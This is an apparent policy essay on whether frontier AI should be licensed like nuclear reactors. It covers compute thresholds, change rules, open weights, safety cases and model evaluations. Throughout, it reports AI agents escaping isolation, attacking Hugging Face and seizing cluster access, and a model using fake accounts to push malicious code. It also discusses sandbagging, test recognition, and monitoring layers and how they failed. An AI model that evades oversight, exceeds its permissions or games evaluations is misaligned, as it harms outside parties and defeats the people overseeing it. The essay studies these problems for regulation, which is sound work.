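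OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. The company reports that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The tendency seems to have appeared mainly in agents stuck on problems they could not solve. An examiner who tested the model only on problems it could solve might have found nothing wrong, and the mistaken approval would have covered every copy. The closest nuclear equivalent is an error in a certified standard design, which could affect every plant built to it.

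### Why a hosted model can be easier to regulate

A reactor keeps producing heat after its operators stop the chain reaction. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, puts this heat at about 6 to 7% of full power just after shutdown and below 1% within a day. In a large plant, 1% is still 30 million watts, and without cooling the fuel can melt. The NRC's *RHR Shutdown Requirements* therefore treats removing this heat as an important safety function.

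A hosted model stops when its developer's servers stop running it. One correction to the weights reaches every customer, whereas a change to a reactor design requires work at each plant. Models are also far cheaper to test. Nobody would melt down a series of reactors to see how they fail, but a developer can run a model through thousands of difficult situations in a few days and repeat the tests after making changes.

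These advantages could make a license for a hosted model more flexible than one for a reactor. An agency could grant it provisionally and withdraw it later, and a wrong decision would be easier to correct.

The July incident is a warning against expecting too much from these advantages, though. OpenAI blocked one known weakness and rebuilt the shared service early that month, but by July 8 the agents had found another way onto the internet. An off switch also helps only if someone knows to use it, and OpenAI's security monitoring didn't flag the activity until July 19, about six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. By then the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The harm also came from a test, and testing is supposed to make AI easier to regulate.

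### Stolen weights, a copied reactor and a tutor with tools

Someone who steals nuclear fuel has to carry away heavy, radioactive material, and the loss shows up in the owner's inventory. A thief can copy a frontier model's weights and leave the originals in place, so the developer may not notice. The regulatory advantages of a hosted model don't apply to the stolen copy, and revoking the developer's license after the theft would punish the company without making anyone safer. A license could reduce the danger only by requiring strong security from the time the weights become worth stealing.

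If anyone could copy a reactor for free, scientists would still understand its physics and measure its radiation as well as they do now. The NRC's review of the design would become more valuable, because one review would cover every copy. But site permits and resident inspectors would be of little use once copies were running in places the NRC didn't know about.

AI models pose two separate problems for licensing. They are poorly understood, which makes it hard to decide whether one deserves a license. They are also easy to copy, which would make a license hard to enforce even if scientists understood the models perfectly. A reactor that could be copied as easily would still need uranium, just as a copied model needs chips, so a government might try to control the input. That is part of the reasoning behind compute thresholds. This approach suits training better than use, because running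 a copy takes far less hardware than training the original. A model whose weights never leave well-guarded servers is much more like an ordinary reactor, because outsiders can't easily copy it.

An AI model's hazard depends partly on the product it is used in, whereas a reactor's hazard stays the same whoever uses its electricity. The same weights could run both a chemistry tutor that only exchanges text with students and an agent that can run commands on a hospital's computers. A mistake by the tutor might lose a student some marks, while the same mistake by the agent could shut down a ward. The tutor isn't harmless, since a student might ask it about poisons, but a person would have to act on its answers.

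According to Kierans and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk because of their intended uses, such as hiring or border control. It separately regulates general-purpose models whose capabilities could cause widespread harm, whatever their intended use. A licensing law would need a similar division, because rules for models alone would treat the tutor and the hospital agent alike, and rules for uses alone would not have covered OpenAI's research model, which had no customers.

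Nuclear history suggests that lawmakers shouldn't expect the technical facts alone to settle which uses of a technology are dangerous. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich argues that peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology were not always easy to tell apart, contrary to common belief. She writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where the line was, and that governments settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation. Her examples come from international control, but the lesson also applies to a domestic agency that has to decide when an AI tutor has acquired enough tools to count as a different kind of system.

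### Whether the hazard is catastrophic

The Hugging Face attack was far from a catastrophe, and some well-informed people doubt that AI models are a catastrophic hazard. AI Frontiers' essay, written a year before the attack, argued that it was still uncertain whether AI's help with weapons of mass destruction was a real or hypothetical danger. It compared AI to a larger supply of physics PhDs, which would also make such weapons easier to build but which nobody regulates like a weapon.

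Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) after the attack, and they concede much more in it. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Two of them had earlier described AI as "normal technology", and had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

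They doubt that a model's capabilities translate directly into effects in the world. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They criticize the belief, which they find among both AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. They apply the argument mainly to AI's benefits, but it can also be applied to harms. Somebody with a model's recipe for a weapon would still need a laboratory, materials and skill.

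They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, stopping one company's model will only delay the spread of its capabilities, and society will need to be able to withstand attacks and recover from them. They call this resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, was more pessimistic. Soon after the investigation's report came out, she published *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Speaking only for herself, she calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also calls it a warning shot, and agrees with Kapoor and colleagues that comparable models, including open-source ones, will soon be common. That makes the incident more worrying if defenses don't improve as quickly.

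The argument that obstacles to adoption slow AI's effects is weaker for cyberattacks than for medicine. A hospital has to decide to adopt a new tool, train its staff and satisfy its regulators, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed nobody's cooperation. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its weaker performance on open-ended tasks. A successful break-in is easy to verify, so by their own account AI should improve quickly at breaking into computers.

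They have a better case on resilience. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion within days, and it says it detected and analyzed the attack largely with its own AI. IT Brief Australia reports that the company first tried commercial frontier models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it turned to an open-weight model running on its own machines. Tighter control of models could have slowed the defenders here, and regulators would have to weigh that drawback before restricting open weights through a license.

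### How far premises 1 and 2 hold

The claim that one failure could harm very many outsiders is plausible for AI, but the evidence is thinner than it is for reactors. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Hundreds of agents have already attacked a company that had no part in building or testing them, and a similar attack could spread much further because many organizations run the same software. For biological weapons, or for a system that escapes human control, the case depends more on argument. Engineers can put an upper limit on the harm from a reactor accident by adding up what the reactor contains. No such limit can be calculated for an AI model, so a catastrophe can't be ruled out this way, but the lack of a limit doesn't show that one could happen. Accepting premise 1 for AI therefore means making a judgment under much greater uncertainty than the NRC faces.

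Whether the harm could be undone or paid for depends on its type and on who holds the weights. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, and OpenAI could quarantine its research model. Nobody can reverse deaths or recall weights that strangers have copied. Kierans and colleagues also argue that the losses from an AI disaster, like those from a nuclear one, could exceed what the industry can compensate. Premise 2 therefore supports strict rules on securing and publishing weights more strongly than equally strict rules on a hosted model that its developer watches closely and can switch off. It also applies as soon as a capable model starts running inside the company, well before release.

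## What exactly would be licensed

An NRC license names a specific operating company and describes a specific plant and site. The people at the controls need their own licenses, which the agency grants after an examination. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also mentions early site permits, which settle questions about a location before a company has chosen a reactor, and manufacturing licenses, for companies that build reactors in one place and install them in another.

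A nuclear inspector at Kemmerer can compare the plant with the one described in its license, but an AI inspector would have more trouble identifying what had been licensed. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) argues that licensing modeled on drug approval fits frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define. A law could license the training run, the model, the developer, the data center, the deployment or a particular use. That choice largely determines whether the license would cover the ways harm arises (premise 4).

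### What each license would catch and miss

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of new aircraft types, would first require a training authorization for any planned run above a large compute threshold. The company's application would describe the model, its expected abilities, the timetable and the security measures. During training, the company and the regulator would settle what the finished model had to demonstrate. If it passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating how the company could use it. Licensing the run lets a regulator demand good security before there are weights to steal, but it doesn't cover smaller runs or runs abroad, and the regulator has to rely on forecasts.

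The model is the closest counterpart to a reactor design. Its weights are a specific file that an examiner can test, and one approval can cover every copy. But approving the file comes too late to prevent harm during training, and it doesn't establish what may happen when a customer connects the model to new tools.

A license for the developer would cover everything the company does, including tests like OpenAI's in July. New York comes closest. From January 2027, under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's owners, offices and contacts. The developer doesn't have to show that anything is safe, so this is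 registration rather than licensing. Regulators would still learn little about any one model from a real developer license, since a careful company can produce a dangerous model. A law could also license the engineers who run capable agents with the safeguards off, much as control-room operators are licensed at nuclear plants.

Data centers are AI's closest equivalent to reactor sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests usage reports and eventually inspections for the largest ones. In one scheme it describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, which protects trade secrets but also means the method can't show whether a model trained in a hidden run is dangerous.

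A deployment license would cover a combination of weights, tools, safeguards and users, which describes the hazard better than the weights alone. It could treat the chemistry tutor and the hospital agent differently. Its weakness is that laws usually define "deploy" in a way that leaves out a company's own use of its model. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines it as making a model available to a third party. But the law also requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months.

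### Compute thresholds

Most of these licenses require a rule for deciding which models are powerful enough to need one. Anderljung and colleagues concede that their definition, based on dangerous abilities, isn't precise enough for a regulation. They suggest first filtering for models trained with very large amounts of computation, which a company can estimate before training starts.

For each token in the training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (another word for a weight) to make its prediction. It needs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. This gives a rule of thumb:

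training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The rule assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the total would fall to 1.2 × 10^25.

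California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26 operations and count the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. The example model is 20% above that threshold and twelve times the EU's, which is 10^25. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model above the EU threshold is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The developer can argue that its model lacks them, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

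None of these laws makes a developer wait for permission. The two states mainly require published safety plans and reports. New York's original act also banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed the ban in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and then meet extra requirements for testing, security and incident reporting, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

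Distillation is one way around a threshold. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability. Suppose the small model has 50 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, including one trillion generated by the example model. Training takes 4.5 × 10^24 operations. Generating that text takes about 2 × 10^24 more, because each token requires roughly two operations per parameter of the example model. The total is below both thresholds.

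The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the computation used to generate private training text toward a model's total, but not the computation that trained the large model. New York's original act covered distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million, as JD Supra reported, but the March amendment dropped that clause too.

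| Model | Training operations | California and New York (10^26) | EU (10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as estimated by Belfield | 2 × 10^25 | Below | Above |
| One trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| The same, with a tenth of the parameters active | 1.2 × 10^25 | Below | Above |
| Small model distilled from it | 6.5 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

In 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley gave GPT-4 as their example of a model whose developer should need a license. GPT-4 would not count as a frontier model under the thresholds now in state law.

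The training total excludes the computation a model does when it is used. When the example model writes a 1,000-token answer, it uses about 2 × 10^15 operations. If a user lets it work through ten million tokens of reasoning and failed attempts, it uses 10,000 times as many and may solve problems that the short answer got wrong. The weights and the training total are the same in both cases. New York's original act required developers to test what a model could do when "executed with increased computational resources", but the amendment replaced those testing rules with a more general duty to publish a safety framework.

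Better algorithms also let developers reach a given ability with less computation. The amount needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, according to a 2023 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. If the computation needed for the example model's abilities fell at that rate, a developer could reproduce them below the states' threshold after about four months and below the EU's after about four and a half years.

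A regulator would need the power to lower a threshold, but the FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to act on them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself. Even an up-to-date threshold works better as a reason to examine a model than as evidence that the model is dangerous or that a smaller one is safe.

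### The nuclear rule on changes

Developers change their models and products far more often than an agency could review them. The NRC has a smaller version of this problem, because a plant operates for decades and its owner keeps replacing parts. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* (section 50.59) lets the owner make minor changes without new approval.

The plant's final safety analysis report serves as the baseline. A change matters under the rule only if it affects a design function, the way operators perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. The owner may then go ahead unless the change would alter the technical specifications in the license or meet any of eight criteria:

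- a more than minimal increase in how often an accident is likely to happen
- a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that safety equipment will malfunction
- a more than minimal increase in the consequences of an accident
- a more than minimal increase in the consequences of a malfunction
- the possibility of a new type of accident
- the possibility of a malfunction with a new result
- a breach or alteration of a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material
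- a departure from the method of analysis behind the safety report

The owner applies these criteria itself. It must record its reasons in writing and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

Suppose a similar rule applied to an AI developer licensed to deploy a text-only assistant for hospitals. Fine-tuning the model on medical records would change a great many weights at once, and nobody can trace the effects as an engineer can trace those of a new valve. So although the change sounds minor, the developer could show that it increased risk only minimally by no other means than repeating its safety tests. If the tests showed that the model had become more likely to help with dangerous requests, the developer would have weakened a barrier and would need approval.

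A new tool is easier to classify. The developer could add a calculator without approval. A tool for running commands on the hospital's computers would need approval, even if the developer thought an accident very unlikely, because it would make a new type of accident possible.

A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer or business customer places ahead of each user's messages. Its nearest nuclear counterpart is an operating procedure, which section 50.59 covers if the safety report describes it. Under the same rule, adding an instruction to answer more briefly would need no review. But if the developer had got its license partly by citing an instruction to ask a nurse before changing a record, deleting that instruction would need at least a written evaluation.

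The rule also covers tests outside the conditions that the safety report analyzed. OpenAI's July test would probably qualify, because the company ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters against hacking switched off. A license with such a clause would have required OpenAI to evaluate the plan in writing first, and to ask for approval if the plan made a new type of accident possible.

This part of nuclear regulation carries over fairly well, but it depends on a good baseline. A plant owner can recognize a new type of accident because the safety report describes the known types, and no AI developer has a comparably complete list. California leaves even more to large developers, who decide for themselves when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new public report and only have to publish how they decide.

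### The argument that licensing can't work

The image-classifier figure comes from *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony. They point out that malicious developers won't apply for a license, so a government would have to watch the data centers where people train models to stop them. As training gets cheaper, it would have to watch ever smaller users and get ever more countries to cooperate.

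Their example was Falcon, then among the most capable open models. Its developers trained it on 384 chips in two months, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the cost at less than $1 million. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, they would have performed roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in that time. California's threshold is more than 300 times higher.

They concede that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible. But they think it would "at most, buy a few years of time", because the cost of matching any given model keeps falling, and eventually too many people will be able to afford it for regulators to police them all.

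The essay also argues that licensing would make AI more dangerous. If only a few companies could build leading models, thousands of products would share each model's security flaws, and those companies would gain great influence over public opinion and their own regulators.

Belfield gives the best reply on feasibility. Matching last year's model gets cheaper, but the cost of building the most capable model has kept rising. Training such a model requires huge data centers and chips from a very concentrated industry. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government could require a license for access to large numbers of advanced chips. He admits that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if algorithms improved sharply or if developers learned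 to spread a large training run over many sites.

The two halves of the essay are also in some tension, because a license that nobody can enforce won't do much to concentrate the industry. Both halves could be true if honest small companies obeyed the law while criminals ignored it. But the license would then still restrain the honest companies, which can also cause harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, belonged to a well-known American company that a regulator could easily have found.

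A delay of a few years may also be valuable, because software companies could use it to fix flaws before attackers had equally capable models. Kapoor, Narayanan and Bommasani made a later version of the argument in 2026, when they predicted that capable models will stay widely available. Their version is harder to answer because lawful models from other countries would be enough to make the license ineffective, even if nobody hid from the police.

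### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case for every kind of license. An agency could require permission to publish weights, but after publication it could no longer enforce any conditions. It would have to assume somebody would remove the safeguards and connect the model to whatever tools they liked. It would therefore have to judge the most dangerous version a skilled person could make, including with techniques not yet invented. The NRC never has to make such a decision, since it can order changes to a licensed plant or shut it down.

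The rule on changes fails as well, because the people making the changes hold no license. Fine-tuning the example model on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, or 1/20,000 of the computation used to train it originally. That could be ample to remove its refusals. Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on its developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original computation. California's definition also appears to leave out small modifiers, since it covers people who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computation to cross the threshold. It is sensible to leave out a hospital adapting a model to its records, but these rules also leave out someone who removes a model's safeguards.

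The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of its paperwork, but not once their model counts as posing systemic risk. A publisher outside Europe or the United States may ignore the law. An American licensing law could forbid domestic companies to host unapproved foreign models, which would affect the many companies that already use Chinese ones, but it would do little to stop a criminal from running a copy on a few rented chips abroad.

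### Licensing by use

The main alternative is to license the uses of models rather than the models themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works this way with medical software. It reviews a program for its intended use, such as finding tumors on scans, and requires stronger evidence for high-risk uses. US law also lets the maker's application include a plan for future changes to the program. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, much as under section 50.59.

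An examiner can answer a question like "Does this program find tumors reliably?" far more easily than "Is this model safe?" The license would also apply to a hospital that built its product on an open-weight model from abroad. Many agencies already have authority over AI in their fields, and Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that a single AI super-regulator could duplicate or contradict their work. The license would also cover small models, which answers an objection in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* that a license limited to efforts above a certain scale is insufficient.

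But the FDA's method depends on somebody declaring a use. Criminals won't declare theirs, and an unreleased research model has no single use to declare, nor does a general-purpose agent that can send email, write programs and spend money. Licensing by use works well for hospitals, banks and other regulated businesses, but it misses most of the catastrophic harms that lead people to propose an NRC for AI.

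### How far premise 4 holds

No single license covers all the routes to harm. The best combination would license the few companies able to train the most capable models, set conditions on their security, internal use and testing, and require separate approval for major deployments and for publishing weights. That would cover harm from a company's own experiments and products and make theft less likely. It would not cover foreign developers, copies already in circulation, or small models that had caught up with the larger ones.

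Premise 4 is therefore strongest when a dangerous ability first appears, since only a few companies with enormous data centers are likely to have it. In the rough calculation of a license's value, c (the share of the danger that the license covers) starts high and shrinks as other developers catch up. It could drop suddenly if one of them published its model's weights. A reactor license doesn't lose coverage this way, because a competitor's progress doesn't make an existing plant harder to supervise.

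## What must be shown before a license is granted

Even a license that covered every route to harm would achieve little if the agency couldn't tell a safe model from a dangerous one (premise 3). Nuclear regulators have spent decades working out what evidence to demand and how to check it. AI developers have begun to borrow one of the nuclear industry's methods, the safety case, but they have much weaker evidence to support it.

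### How a reactor company demonstrates safety

The company starts with a list of design-basis accidents. Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers writing for the AI Now Institute, define these as accidents that a plant must withstand without harm to people or the environment. For an ordinary water-cooled reactor, the list includes a sudden break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water. The company must assume that a piece of emergency equipment fails at the same time, and show that the rest can still cool the fuel. Under a long-standing NRC limit, the metal tubes around the fuel must not get hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) during this accident, because hotter metal reacts quickly with steam and turns brittle.

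Nobody can break the pipe in a finished plant to see what happens, so the company calculates the result with a computer model of water, steam and heat. It must also validate the model by comparing its predictions with experiments. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, researchers in Idaho simulated pipe breaks in a small test reactor, and engineers used the measurements to check their models.

The calculation includes margins for error. In the traditional method, the company assumes that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power and that the fuel gives off 20% more decay heat than a 1971 industry standard predicts. If the calculated temperature is still below the limit, the temperature in the real plant should be even lower. A company can use more realistic assumptions instead, but then it must work out how wrong they might be.

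The design also needs several independent barriers, an approach the National Academies call defense in depth. The fuel tubes, steel vessel and containment building each hold in radioactive material, so no single failure should release it. The barriers must not share a weakness. If one flood can disable both a pump and its backup, for example, the backup adds little protection against floods.

All of this goes into the safety analysis report. NRC staff review it chapter by chapter, using a published guide to what they should check, and send the company written questions. They don't count a safety feature in a design's favor until the company has supplied analysis and test data. Some developers of advanced reactors say their designs hold so little radioactive material that they don't need a massive concrete containment, and they may be right, but they have to prove it. Oklo thought an industry-backed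 method of analysis was needlessly complicated for its very small reactor, so it submitted a simpler one, which the NRC was willing to consider.

### American rules and British safety cases

The NRC traditionally tells applicants in some detail what a water-cooled plant must have, and they show that their plant complies. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets broader goals and requires the license holder to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for a stated use. British law also requires the license holder to reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", which means it must make an improvement unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk.

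The two systems differ in who has to identify the hazards. A company can follow detailed rules and still miss a danger that the people who wrote them overlooked. To write a safety case, it has to find the dangers itself, and the case is incomplete if it misses one. Inspectors have a harder job under the British system, though, because they have to judge an unfamiliar argument instead of checking a plant against a list.

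In practice the systems overlap. British inspectors work from published principles, and the National Academies describe the NRC as moving toward rules that set a safety objective and let the company choose how to meet it. One reason for this move is that rules written for water-cooled reactors fit other designs badly, which is partly why TerraPower needed exemptions.

This problem would be worse for frontier AI because regulators have no long record of similar models on which to base detailed rules, so the safety case is the more natural method to borrow. *Certified Safe* combines the two methods. The regulator would write a list of requirements for each model, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. It includes both tasks among its five major challenges, because nobody yet knows how to write a complete list or design experiments reliable enough to show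 that a model meets it.

### AI evaluations and AI safety cases

Developers evaluate models by setting written questions on dangerous subjects, giving agents practical tasks such as breaking into a practice network, and hiring experts to try to get around the safeguards. They also stage situations in which a model could misbehave and record what it does. Each result is evidence about the situation tested, so developers have to explain in a safety case why the results also justify a conclusion about untested situations.

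*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes a safety case, which assesses a particular system, from the safety frameworks that AI companies already publish, which set policy for the whole company. The paper argues that writing out the argument for a system's safety makes gaps easier for the developer and outsiders to find, and that regulators could use the safety case to judge whether a company has met their requirements.

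OpenAI moved toward safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, it argued that structured safety documents should be mandatory before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behavior emerges at each level of capability. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, OpenAI said that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

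A Japanese news article on the November document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short of its standard. The company also describes its safeguards as defense in depth, with four layers:

- alignment, which means training the model to behave as its developers intend
- isolation from files, tools and networks that the model doesn't need
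- filters that block dangerous requests and actions
- monitoring, with people ready to intervene

During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. On September 20, an agent in training got around the isolation by sending questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

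So one layer caught what another had missed, which is how defense in depth is supposed to work. The July incident is less encouraging, because the agents used the same software-installation service to get past both the barrier between agents and the barrier to the internet. A nuclear examiner would look for this kind of shared weakness.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a full argument of this type about misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Two of its eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment. Anthropic supports the second claim with its experience with earlier models and adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. It lists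 what could undermine the argument, including sudden changes as models grow and the possibility that the models are better at recognizing tests than it believes.

### A safety case about biological weapons

A developer that wants to release a hosted model might claim that it doesn't materially help a novice make a biological weapon. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) starts its own example from hazardous events of this kind, as older safety-critical industries do.

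The developer first has to define "novice" and "help". A novice might be someone with no laboratory training, and help has to mean help beyond what that person could get from books, websites and models already available. An AI agency would probably have to decide how much help is "material", just as nuclear regulators had to decide what counts as "adequate protection" because Congress never defined it.

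The claim could then rest on four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Even without safeguards, the model adds little to what a novice can do | Written tests, questioning by expert biologists, laboratory trials with novices | Testers who use the model less skillfully than a determined attacker would |
| B. The safeguards block dangerous help | Long, well-funded attempts by experts to get around them | A new method of attack |
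| C. Users can't obtain an unprotected version | Security audits, limits on fine-tuning | Theft or publication of the weights |
| D. The company would notice and stop someone who was getting help in pieces | Exercises in which testers pose as attackers | An attacker who spreads the work over several companies' models |

Sub-claim A is enough by itself, because a model that can't help doesn't need safeguards to stop it from helping. If A is false or uncertain, the developer needs B and C, with D as a further layer in case the safeguards fail. A company that publishes its weights can rely only on A.

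The best available evidence for A includes *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomized trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is much better evidence than a written exam because it tests whether people can carry out a procedure by hand, not just whether they know the steps.

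"No significant difference" doesn't mean no difference, however. Suppose, for illustration, that a trial of this size put about 76 people in each group and that 10% of each group succeeded. The standard error of the difference between the groups would be

√(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 76) ≈ 0.049

and the 95% margin of error would be about 9.5 percentage points either way. The result would therefore be compatible with AI help nearly doubling the success rate. If AI help really did double it from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time. A regulator might reasonably care about a doubling, so it would want a larger trial or several of them.

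The trial also leaves the claim unproved for newer models. Models of late 2026 are far more capable, so they may give a novice better help with an experiment that has gone wrong. Some evidence supports this concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company has strong biological safeguards partly because it has "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with biological work. The remark doesn't show how large the effect was, but it suggests that Anthropic's argument now relies mainly on the safeguards rather than on sub-claim A.

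A new laboratory trial for every model would be slow. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 on models from the middle of 2025, which developers had replaced long before the end of that year. A regulator might use quick written tests instead, if researchers had first checked how well the scores predict success in the laboratory. That check would resemble validating a reactor model, but it would require trials with several AI models of different strengths, because one trial with no clear effect can't show at what score the danger begins.

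### Why the evidence is weaker than for a reactor

The main difference is that no validated theory links an AI model's training to its behavior. An engineer who has tested a cooling system at two pressures can often calculate what it will do at a pressure in between, because the same physics applies. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate how a model will behave in a new situation from its good behavior in others, so an examiner can't assume that good behavior during training will continue after release.

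Tests can also miss abilities. A model may fail a task it can do because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. It may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Sub-claim A depends on failed tests, which only suggest that an ability is absent, whereas a successful test proves that it exists. The sub-claim will therefore always be harder to prove than to refute.

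Unlike a valve, a language model may also behave differently when it picks up clues from an artificial scenario that it is being tested. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, shows why this matters. AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports.

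Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Their training may have improved, or they may have recognized that they were being evaluated. Only the first explanation would support a license, and the test scores look the same either way. Two expert organizations with good access to the models couldn't settle the matter, so a new agency would probably struggle too.

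Cheap repetition of the tests reduces random error, but it doesn't help if every run contains the same clue that the situation is artificial.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's argument

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports is the closest thing to an NRC-style review of an AI safety case. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026.

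Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

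The review was much lighter than the NRC's review of a reactor. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, though it did neither. NRC staff can keep asking questions, and the applicant gets no license until it answers them.

METR has reached similar verdicts on another part of Anthropic's reports, on the risk of AI automating research and development. METR (2026) found in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

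An agency with the NRC's burden of proof would have had to treat these findings differently than METR did. A reviewer can believe that a model is probably safe and still find that the developer hasn't shown it. METR could publish both opinions and leave the decision to Anthropic. A licensing agency would have to refuse the license or accept something weaker than the "reasonable assurance" the NRC requires.

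### Nuclear comparisons without nuclear evidence

Heidy Khlaaf argues that the leaders of AI companies compare AI with nuclear technology to show how powerful it is, but don't offer nuclear-grade assurance, which would include a defined system, a list of hazards and evidence that each is under control. She reasons that if they believe the comparison, they should accept the nuclear industry's standard of proof.

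She and Guerra add that AI companies, which want electricity for their data centers quickly, are putting pressure on nuclear regulation itself. They accuse the companies and their allies of using a supposed AI arms race to justify loosening long-established nuclear safety standards. The two engineers also object to using language models to write reactor licensing documents. In their view, the purpose of licensing is to reason about a plant's safety, weigh alternative designs and explain why the plant is safe. A machine-written report could have every required chapter without anyone having done that thinking.

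Khlaaf is right about the gap in evidence, and OpenAI largely concedes it by describing safety cases as an aspiration. Her argument is less convincing about what a regulator should do next. Nuclear-grade assurance may be impossible for today's models, in which case requiring it would amount to a ban. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could also reply that companies should drop the nuclear comparison rather than meet the standard.

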